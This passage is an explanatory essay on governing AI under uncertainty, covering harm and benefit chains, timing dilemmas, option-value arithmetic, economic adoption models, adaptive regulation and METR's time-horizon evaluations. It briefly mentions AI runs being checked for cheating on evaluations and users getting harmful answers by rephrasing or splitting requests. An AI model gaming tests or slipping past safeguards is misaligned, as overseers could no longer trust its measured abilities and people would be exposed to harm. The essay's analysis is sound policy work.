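# Judging the Risks and Benefits of AI at an Early Stage, and What Uncertainty Does to Governance

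## What it means to judge a technology early, and the terms used

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that carries out tasks for which people would need to think. Governments now argue most over general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots and coding assistants. These systems learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then summarise a contract, write a program or draw a picture, though they weren't built specifically for any of these tasks. Governments have to decide what to permit, fund and forbid, and what to promise one another, while these systems are still changing. They faced the same difficulty with cars, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and most of the terms for discussing it are older than today's AI.

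"Early" is an odd word for a technology as widely used as AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the number of users at almost a billion in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies. Their evidence dates from before December 2025. By then, more than half the population used AI in some countries, though the share was probably below a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

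AI is early in a different sense, because the technology changes while people are assessing it. In roughly the year after the first edition of the same survey came out in January 2025, the programming jobs that AI agents (systems that act on a computer with little supervision) could reliably complete grew from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour, at least for some kinds of job. Part of the progress came from letting models use more computing power while they work, so a model can do better than its assessment suggested without anyone training a new one. Uses are also shifting from answering questions to acting on the user's behalf. The safeguards are unfinished too. Users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller ones, and computer scientists cannot yet give the kind of numerical assurance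 of reliability that regulators often demand in older safety-critical industries.

### One capability, two chains

A capability is what an AI system can do under given conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. It does no good or harm until several other things happen.

Benefit: capability → task → adoption → outcome.

Harm: capability → motive or malfunction → access → failed safeguards → exposure → damage.

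An AI system that writes software has the capability to turn a plain request into working code. A hospital might want to use it to write a program that catches double-booked appointments. Adoption would mean paying for the system, checking what it produces and persuading staff to rely on the result. The hoped-for outcome is that patients wait less. The process can fail at any step. The code may run perfectly in a demonstration but fail on the hospital's old records, or double bookings may never have been the reason patients were waiting.

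A criminal gang could use the same system to attack the hospital, since systems that write functional code also help create malware, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The gang's motive is extortion, but it needs access to a capable enough model. The developer's safeguards also have to fail, so that the model complies and nobody notices and closes the account. The hospital must have a flaw in a machine that the gang can reach. Damage follows only if the attack then destroys or locks something important and the hospital has no good backup. Harm can also start without an attacker. For example, the system might write faulty code for the hospital's own booking program, which the hospital has given it access to. If a tired reviewer approves the code, appointments for urgent patients could be lost.

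Both chains start from the same ability, so a government cannot simply remove the dangerous half. The overlap is closest in finding flaws in existing software. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders repair such flaws and attackers exploit them, and the survey leaves open which side will gain more. A high score on such a test is therefore evidence that AI will have a large effect on security, but poor evidence of whether that effect will be helpful or harmful.

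People who agree about the capability can disagree widely about the harm because the chance that the whole harm chain completes is the product of the chances of its links, each taken on the assumption that the earlier links have held. If each of the five links after the capability has a chance of one half, the product is about 3%. If each has a chance of 80%, it is about 33%. In this invented example, moderate differences over each link multiply into a tenfold difference over the whole chain. The product also covers only one attempt, and a gang that fails at one hospital can try the next. The chances in the benefit chain multiply in the same way, but over fewer links.

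Benefits and harms differ in who has reason to track them. A hospital that pays for software has good reason to find out whether it works. But harm often affects someone outside the transaction, such as a person whose face appears in a fake intimate image, and a company that isn't harmed itself has less reason to look for it.

### Risk, uncertainty and what a government does not know

Most later writers use the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). "Risk" covers cases where someone knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. "Uncertainty" covers cases where no one can know this, generally because the situation is so nearly unique that there is no group of similar cases. A bank that accepts thousands of small AI-written changes to its programs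 can record how many fail, so the chance that the next one fails is a risk in Knight's sense. The first AI-assisted attack to bring down a national power grid would fall under uncertainty, because there would be no earlier attacks of that kind to count.

Knight added the qualification that a person who faces only a single case tends to express an opinion as odds and to act on it as on any other odds. Governments can likewise treat an expert's "5% chance of catastrophe" as if it were an insurer's figure, although it rests on judgement.

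Even long experience does not always turn uncertainty into risk. *Keep it complex* (Stirling, 2010) examined 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies, one of the most mature fields of quantitative comparison. Many of the studies gave tiny margins of error or none, yet results across the studies differed by orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Estimates for AI are unlikely to do better. Besides risk and uncertainty, Stirling describes ambiguity, where experts disagree about what counts as a benefit or harm, and ignorance, where nobody has yet thought of the outcome that matters. He also reminds advisers that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none. The same is true of benefits that have not yet appeared in statistics.

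It also matters what the uncertainty is about. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, borrows a classification from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, and three of its types fit the decisions here fairly well:

- Uncertainty about capability is largely factual. The system either can or cannot do the thing, and tests can narrow the doubt. They do not always remove it. In 2025 several developers could not exclude the possibility that new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Treating a system as dangerous because its developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability is precautionary classification.
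- Uncertainty about consequences concerns the later links of both chains. Much of it is what Hansson calls possibilistic: people do not know which outcomes are possible, let alone how likely each one is.
- Uncertainty about rivals concerns what another state or company has, and what it would do in response to one's own choices. The second half is interactional uncertainty, and a government cannot reduce it by testing its own country's systems. Outsiders start from behind in any case, because leading companies hold internal systems more capable than the ones they sell.

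Nordström, writing about narrow AI in public services, thinks that uncertainty this deep will not go away with time or new information. The claim looks too strong for AI's capabilities, since tests do settle some questions about them, but it is more plausible for AI's consequences. This matters when deciding whether to wait, because keeping a choice open has value (economists call it option value) only if decision-makers are likely to learn something useful before they have to choose.

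### Two dilemmas of timing

David Collingridge set out the classic problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its harmful social effects to justify controlling it. By the time those effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later the problems were obvious, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

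Economists use "lock-in" for the state in which changing a technology, or the rules for it, has become very costly because much else depends on it. As the economic-history article *path dependence* explains, a railway benefits more from a track gauge as more of its neighbours use it, so a small early lead grows. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models buyers choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. In the model, chance events could commit the whole economy to one technology, not necessarily the efficient one, and ordinary taxes or subsidies could not easily undo the result.

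Parts of AI are already hard to change. A small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues note that repairing a model after deployment disrupts the applications that depend on it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are even harder to fix because their developers cannot recall them. Rules also become hard to change. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, observes that when states toughen an agreement on a technology, they usually add to the soft rules they adopted first rather than start afresh.

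Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cheaply and cost little to fix. Croy reasonably objects that correctability itself costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring a pollution problem that nobody had imagined, so the advice is hardest to apply at the early stage for which Collingridge designed it. Croy concludes that most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and hindsight, and that useful prediction is a matter of degree. An electric car in 1990 was new, for example, but forecasters already knew a great deal about cars. The evidence for predicting AI's risks also varies, since fraud and faulty software have long histories, while systems that escape anyone's control have almost none.

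Bengio and colleagues describe a related but different problem, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government that acts before it has that evidence may entrench useless or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

The two dilemmas differ in what a government risks by waiting or by acting early, although they overlap and people often treat them as one. A government that waits loses control in Collingridge's dilemma because the technology becomes harder to change, while in the evidence dilemma waiting makes people less safe even if the technology stays easy to change. Early on, Collingridge's government knows too little to justify acting, whereas the government in the evidence dilemma can act but may get it wrong. Time also resolves uncertainty less reliably in the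 evidence dilemma. The harms of the car eventually became clear because the car stayed recognisably a car, but developers may have already replaced an AI system by the time there is solid evidence about it.

Some existing rules use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models need stricter treatment. Developers then found that they could raise performance by using more computing power when the model answers, which such a threshold does not count. A regulator worried mainly about Collingridge's problem would want rules and systems that it can change later. One worried mainly about the evidence dilemma would also spend money on getting evidence sooner, through testing and mandatory incident reports.

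### What a state gives up by binding itself

A government can act alone or with others, and joint action varies in how firmly it commits them. Rabitz notes that the first international responses to a new technology are usually political declarations, recommendations or technical guidelines. These are non-binding, which means they record what governments believe or intend, and a state that ignores one may be embarrassed but breaks no law. The Bletchley Declaration, from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, is an example. The safety frameworks that 12 AI companies published or updated in 2025 also began as voluntary pledges, although a few jurisdictions are now turning some of the practices into legal requirements.

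A binding commitment is a legal obligation. A state that joins a treaty agrees to owe something to the other parties, and it breaches the treaty if it fails to deliver. A treaty may still require little, such as an annual report, while a non-binding declaration may promise a great deal. Enforcement is not guaranteed and depends on whether the parties can detect a breach and are willing to respond to it.

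A state that joins a treaty first loses the freedom to change the agreed rules alone. If evidence next year shows that a rule was mistaken, a government can amend its own statute, but it must get the other parties' agreement to amend a treaty, or withdraw. Bengio and colleagues list similar drawbacks of international coordination: it constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments and makes it harder to fit rules to local conditions. The state may also give up an advantage over rivals. If it accepts a limit on what its companies build, it loses whatever they would have built and has to trust that others are not secretly building it. Such agreements usually need reporting and monitoring, so the state also gives up some secrecy.

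In return, the state gets restraint by others, which it cannot obtain alone. A strict national law does little against harm from a system built abroad, and companies may move to escape the law. Negotiators can also reduce what a state gives up by joining. For example, a sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, so that an early mistake does not last for ever.

Two claims need testing. The first is that people can judge AI's benefits more confidently than its risks. Adopters look for benefits and see them in everyday use, whereas the gravest harms are rare and therefore hard to measure. But adopting AI does not guarantee the intended benefit, and a hospital that counts finished programs still has to measure whether patients wait less. The second claim is that uncertainty keeps states from binding themselves. Rabitz identifies uncertainty as one of two obstacles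 to strong early agreements, along with the unequal spread of technology between states. The wish to keep options open is another reason for states to avoid commitments. Yet states may accept a fair rule more easily when they cannot tell who will gain from it, a condition known as the veil of uncertainty. And a government that cites uncertainty when it refuses a treaty may in fact be protecting a technological lead or its voters' jobs.

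## Statistical and decision models for a single regulator

The claim that people can judge AI's benefits more confidently than its risks is partly about sample sizes, so some of it can be settled with arithmetic. Arithmetic also helps in deciding whether to act now or wait. Both problems are simplest for a single regulator with no rival state that might continue developing AI whatever the regulator decides.

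### What a clean record can show

If testers run an AI system through n trials and never see a certain harm, the harm could still occur, but they can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than about 3/n of cases. If each trial had a chance p of causing the harm, the chance of never seeing it in n trials would be (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

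Drug researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. About 16 liver problems were expected, however, because some patients develop them with or without the drug, so the study added a comparison group of similar size. A regulator counting AI-assisted frauds would need a similar comparison, because fraud also happens without AI.

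The bound is an upper limit, and in a small study it is high. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it can make a side effect that nobody observed look more common than it is. The bound is also reliable only if the study would have detected side effects that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

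Detecting an average benefit takes far fewer participants than detecting a rare harm. Suppose an AI tool raises people's scores at some task by 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread), which would lift an average worker above about 62% of colleagues. For an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with human subjects needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² people in each group, or about 175. All 350 participants add information to the estimate, whereas in a trial for a rare harm nearly every participant has the same result, which is that no harm occurred.

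If a harm has a one in ten million chance of occurring per use, ten thousand tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. In a billion uses, roughly one for each person who uses AI, the expected number of cases is 100, but the clean test record would have been consistent with as many as 300,000 cases. Testers would need 30 million clean trials to lower the upper limit on the rate to its true value.

Whether the 100 cases matter depends on how much each one costs. At $1,000 each, they add a hundredth of a cent to the cost per use, which a sensible regulator would ignore, but at $1 billion each, they add $100 per use.

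How easily a benefit or harm can be measured depends on how often it occurs, how large it is and how soon it appears. Frequent harms are easy to count. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice 5% of the time, checking about 460 answers is enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. Diffuse, long-run benefits are harder to measure. The sample a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a gain of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 39,000 people per group. If the gain takes ten years to appear, there may be nobody left without AI to serve as a comparison. Rare benefits are as hard to detect as rare harms, and a one-in-ten-million chance of finding a new medicine would almost certainly go unseen in 10,000 tests. The average gains that companies report are therefore fairly solid evidence, but predictions of AI-discovered cures rest on evidence about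 as weak as that for predictions of AI-caused disasters.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, and the resulting estimate can be too high or too low. Testers who search for failures instead of sampling at random may find in an afternoon one that ordinary users would meet once in millions of attempts. Attackers also search for failures, so they may often trigger one that honest users rarely meet. And because millions of people use copies of the same model, a single flaw can cause failures in many places at once, so "one hundred expected cases" could mean none for years and then thousands in one week.

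### When waiting pays

Economists worked out the value of waiting in a debate about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered projects whose environmental costs are uncertain and irreversible, and concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict them somewhat. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, illustrates the idea with tropical rainforest. People know fairly well what timber and farmland are worth, but know much less about the value of the standing forest. If scientists are likely to learn that value, a government should clear less forest today, even though the research may show that the forest is worth less than people believed. A finding that it is worth more would be useful only if the forest had not already been cleared.

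In an invented example, a government can adopt an AI system across its public services now or one period later. Adoption yields a benefit of 10 in each period, but the system has a 0.1 probability of being harmful, in which case it causes a one-off loss of 150. Full adoption is irreversible, so the benefits continue even if the loss occurs.

Adopting now is worth 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150, or 5. Suppose the government waits and meanwhile learns from others, such as university researchers, whether the system is safe. It then adopts in the second period only if the system is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. But if the government can learn this only by using the system, waiting leaves it knowing no more than before. Adopting in the second period would then be worth 10 − 15, or −5, so the government declines and waiting is worth 0.

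The government could also run a trial at one tenth of the scale, with one tenth of the benefit and loss. The trial yields 1 and has an expected loss of 1.5. If it reveals whether the system is harmful, the government can end the trial if it is and adopt the system in full if it is safe, which adds 9 and brings the total to 8.5.

| Choice in the first period | Truth arrives from outside | Only use reveals the truth |
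|---|---|---|
| Adopt in full | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 9 | 0 |
| Trial at one tenth of the scale | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value as the difference between what waiting is worth to someone who expects to learn and what it is worth to someone who doesn't, which here is 9 − 0, or 9. In the theory of business investment, Dixit and Pindyck compare the best choice when postponement is possible with the best choice when it is now or never, which gives 9 − 5, or 4. Fisher argues that the two measures are equivalent. They are equal if a decision-maker who could not learn would wait anyway, but in this example such a government would adopt, so they differ. The 4 is probably more useful to a minister, since it is what she gives up by adopting at once.

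Waiting has this value only under three conditions, which guidance from the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises mostly rich countries, lists as uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Even then, waiting may lose more than it gains. If the probability of the loss were 5%, adopting now would be worth 12.5 and waiting for outside information only 9.5. The two options are worth the same when the probability is about 7%.

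### Acemoglu and Lensman: learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a whole economy in which each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster at an unknown date. A disaster would damage every sector using the technology, and some of them could not switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, on the reasoning that an AI system that writes better will also write better disinformation. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, and they learn at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology.

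In this model, a social planner adopts the technology in a sector once its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the probability that a disaster is coming, times the rate at which it would arrive, times the chance that the sector could not stop using the technology, times the discounted value of the damage and lost output. The planner therefore starts with the least dangerous sectors and adds others as years pass without a disaster. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up later.

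Adoption can be very slow. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, and a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if one is coming. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and damages run from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year. Much of the delay comes from the model's learning rule, under which 20 years without a disaster lower the probability of disaster only to about 8%, and it takes 40 years to reach 3%.

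If the technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years, which suggests, surprisingly, that a better technology should spread more slowly. This is partly because its damage also grows faster, and partly because of discounting. At the example's 4% discount rate, a stream of output growing at 2.6% is worth about 71 times its current annual value, and one growing at 3.8% is worth 500 times. Missing the first year therefore loses about 1/71 of the total value in the slow case and 1/500 in the fast case. The present value of permanent damage rises by the same factor as that of output, so avoiding damage becomes far more important than starting early. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero.

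The paradox arises only if damages are large. When they are smaller than the technology's own output, faster growth calls for faster adoption, though still in stages. The paradox also requires a planner who cares about output centuries away almost as much as about this year's, which no elected government has done. And the 40- and 60-year figures depend on chosen parameters. The 20%, for example, is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves call the parameters hugely uncertain. They are too uncertain to set a timetable by, but the case for adopting in stages holds under most changes to them, as long as the assumption about learning is right.

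Private firms would adopt the technology faster than the planner would because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems, but it requires detailed knowledge of the damages. A uniform tax delays everyone without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a rule they call a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors may use the technology freely and high-damage sectors must wait until a set date. In their model, some version of this rule always improves on leaving firms alone.

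### Gans: learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, asks the same question as Acemoglu and Lensman but changes the assumption about learning. He calls their version "lab learning" because the evidence arrives without anyone adopting the technology. In his own model, adoption produces the evidence. A planner chooses what share of possible uses to allow in each of two periods. If the technology is harmful, the damage exceeds the benefit, and the chance that the planner finds out after the first period equals the share of uses allowed, so a planner who bans the technology learns nothing.

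If adoption is reversible, learning from use is always a reason to speed up. The earlier example shows this if the loss of 150 recurs in every period of use and the government can withdraw the system once it knows about the harm. Full adoption has an expected value of −5 in the first period, so a government looking only at that period would refuse. But use in the first period shows whether the system is harmful, which raises the expected value of the second period to 9. The total is 4, compared with zero for a ban. Under lab learning, reversible adoption today doesn't affect what anyone knows tomorrow, so learning gives no reason to speed up or slow down.

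Gans distinguishes optimistic planners, who would adopt a technology if no further evidence were coming, from pessimistic ones, who would not. When adoption is irreversible and learning comes from use, optimists should adopt more slowly, because they might get stuck with a harmful technology. Some pessimists should adopt a little, because otherwise they cannot find out if they are wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to delay holds for optimists whether or not learning comes from use, as long as adoption is irreversible.

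Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments, like the trial in the table, over a pause. But in Gans's reversible case the best choice is always full adoption or none, because he assumes that the chance of discovering harm shrinks with the scale of use. A trial at one tenth of the scale then misses nine out of ten harmful technologies. In the earlier example, the government would still be unwilling to adopt in the second period after such a trial, and the trial would be worth −0.5 instead of 8.5. A trial beats immediate adoption only if it detects a harmful system at least roughly three times in four.

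The rule of three implies that a small trial can detect harms that appear reliably wherever people use the system, such as biased hiring decisions, but gives a regulator very little information about a harm that occurs once in ten million uses.

Gans has a good argument that AI's social effects have to be learned from use, because a laboratory can measure a system's direct effect but not what happens once everyone has adjusted to it. Generative AI may sap students' motivation by making schoolwork harder to assess, or it may give them a patient tutor, and the harm could well come before the benefit. Dangerous capabilities are different. A regulator can investigate before release whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and it would be morally indefensible to learn this from use. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, but leave the matter to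 future work. A regulator would therefore do better to consider, for each harm, whether a laboratory can reveal it and whether the government can withdraw the technology. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but not an open-weight model.

A third option, which Gans suggests, is to invest early in cyber-security, social insurance and trusted records of historical documents, so that misuse does less harm. In the reversible case, this makes learning from use less urgent, because there is less damage for learning to prevent.

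### Precaution and expected value

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is risk-neutral, so she treats a 10% chance of losing 150 the same as a certain loss of 15. But she is still cautious. Expected-value reasoning, which multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results, therefore already leads to some precaution.

Supporters of the precautionary principle generally want more, though how much depends on the version. The mild version, in the Rio Declaration that governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment summit, holds that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few economists would object, since a 10% chance of a large loss is far from certain but clearly worth some expense to prevent. A stronger version forbids the use of a technology until whoever wants to use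 it has shown that it is safe. This has some merit, because developers know more about their systems than anyone else and collect the profits, while a country that permits a catastrophe cannot correct the mistake.

The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids nearly everything, including precaution. Showing that a harm is rarer than one in ten million takes 30 million trials without that harm, which developers can rarely run without releasing the system. Bans fail the same test. If a hospital may not use a system that would have caught tumours earlier, patients die because of the delay, and nobody has shown that the ban is safe. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) makes the point more generally by describing regulation as a kind of technology, with benefits and "countervailing harms".

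Restricting the principle to irreversible harm helps less than it seems to. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. A supporter could reply that the principle should cover only losses from which a society could not recover. That is a much better principle, but it would not apply to most AI rules, and it still requires weighing probabilities, because someone must decide which catastrophe scenarios are credible enough to count.

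One weakness of expected-value reasoning is that the probabilities may be invented. In the example, adopting now is worth 5 if the chance of harm is 10%, 12.5 if it is 5%, and −10 if it is 20%. An unprecedented AI disaster is a case of Knight's uncertainty, so a result calculated to one decimal place can easily rest on a guess.

Very large losses make this worse. Suppose a loss of 10 has a one-in-five chance, and each tenfold larger loss is five times less likely. A loss of 100 then has a chance of one in 25, and a loss of 1,000 a chance of one in 125. These losses add 2, 4 and 8 to the expected loss, and the contributions keep doubling. The total therefore depends almost entirely on where the analyst stops, and most of it comes from outcomes never seen in a test. Risk-neutrality is also a strange attitude to a gamble that a country can take only once. Acemoglu and Lensman cite work by the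 economist Charles Jones in which whether to use a life-threatening AI depends crucially on how averse people are to risk.

On balance, the objection to strong precaution seems more damaging, because a regulator can partly avoid the other objection. It can calculate the probability of harm at which its decision would change, instead of estimating the actual probability. In the example, this threshold is 7% if outside evidence is on its way, and about 13% if the only alternative is to give up the technology permanently. A regulator that cannot put a number on the risk may still be able to judge whether it is above or below 7%. This method doesn't help when losses have no clear upper limit. In those cases, it is easier to defend a hard cap on what developers may do, set without claiming that much calculation lies behind it.

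### Rules that change with the evidence

Adaptive regulation means writing rules that a regulator expects to revise, and planning how it will get the evidence to revise them. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends it as the default for new technologies, with periodic reviews and checks on how earlier rules turned out.

Suppose a regulator lets a system expand tenfold each time it completes a stage without causing a certain harm. By the rule of three, after n uses without the harm, its rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, so at every stage the next 10n uses should produce no more than about 30 cases on average. If the developer instead jumps from 10,000 tests straight to a billion uses, that limit rises to 300,000 cases. A harm with a one-in-ten-million chance per use has about a 63% chance of appearing within the first 10 million uses. It would almost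 certainly appear by 100 million, when the expected number of cases is still only ten. The scheme works only if the harm appears quickly, someone is looking for it, and a few dozen cases are tolerable.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) derive a similar policy from a more general model. People learn both by using a technology and by waiting, use is irreversible, and a firm decides how fast to expand. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but cares too little about the harms or too much about the gains. They show that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in.

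The regulator calculates the cap as if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, so it doesn't need to know what the firm knows. The cap stops a firm that wants to expand faster. A firm that expands more slowly does so because it sees a reason to keep its options open, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the public does at least as well in that case. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator will never have reason to abandon halfway. The proof does not determine the height of the cap. To set it, the regulator still needs a prior probability that the technology is dangerous, and the guarantee does not protect it if that prior is badly informed.

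Several proposals would build such flexibility into law. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a contained experiment, then use the results to permit or withdraw the system. An article in the JOLT Digest, from a Harvard law journal, suggests that legislators pass contingent laws now, with different rules taking effect automatically depending on what AI turns out to do. This would avoid waiting for a legislature that is slow and may be divided or distracted when the evidence arrives. But legislators would have to choose a measurable trigger in advance, and the compute thresholds in existing laws show how quickly such a measure can become outdated.

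Flexibility has drawbacks. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024), which argues that AI and its governance should evolve together, concedes that this approach may bring too little oversight and depth. Every review gives companies another chance to lobby, and people may find ways round a rule while the regulator is still studying it. Investors also react to rules that do not exist yet. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. A sunset clause gives a bad rule an end date, but companies then also know how long they need to stall.

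All these schemes assume that time brings either information or protection. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much can depend on that assumption. It models a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe at about 1% and to delay AI progress by no more than a year, since a longer delay might let a rival catch up. The scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. This takes 18 months at full speed, so it can take at most 30 months under the promise.

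Without protection, the final system would carry about 57 times the acceptable risk, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. That takes about 17 of the 30 months if all available computing power goes to safety. If the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. He fitted that productivity to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe.

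## Tests of what AI systems can do

A regulator has to know what a system can do before judging whether the chance of harm is above or below 7%. Developers and outside testers find this out through evaluations, which are structured tests of a system's capability or behaviour. An evaluation consists of many runs, each a single attempt at one task, scored as a success or a failure. Turning those scores into a claim such as "this system can do a day's programming" takes several steps, and each step adds assumptions that the headline number doesn't show.

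### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely quoted claims of this kind come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The system is usually several times faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works alone for two hours.

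The version of the suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber-security. A program scores every answer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR works out how long each task takes a human. Professionals typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. METR could not get usable times this way for 29% of the tasks, so it relies on an expert's estimate for those.

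The AI system then attempts the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and adjust the set-up on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six independent times on each task in a larger set, and human reviewers check any run that looks like cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

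Finally, METR fits a curve for each system that relates success to task length:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. A more able system has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the value at which p is 0.8.

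Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of two hours, and β is 0.6. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by about 45%. The system would complete 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks, and it would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. The 50% and 80% horizons are similarly far apart for real systems. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more, but its 80% horizon was about four hours, as Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

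GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% time horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. That rate is an average across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks a system can do, and running it again would not help with the ones it always fails.

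The human times are probably the weakest part of the method. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that they come from a very small and biased sample of people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to see how much errors in these times matter. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because the people who finish a hard task tend to be the quick ones. A systematic error in the times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

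METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later estimates are nearer four. ErnestScribbler's variations affected the growth rate much less, changing the doubling time by less than 10%. This is expected if every human time is too long by the same factor, because all the horizons then shift together and their growth rate stays the same. The argument would fail if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

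However, steady growth in hours does not mean steady growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A government can have some confidence that systems are improving quickly on tasks like these, but should be wary of any rule that depends on whether a system's horizon is eight hours or 16.

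### When systems outgrow the test

METR needs some tasks that a system can do and some that it cannot, or it has too little data to constrain the long end of the curve. This became a problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so METR's estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of five to 66 hours.

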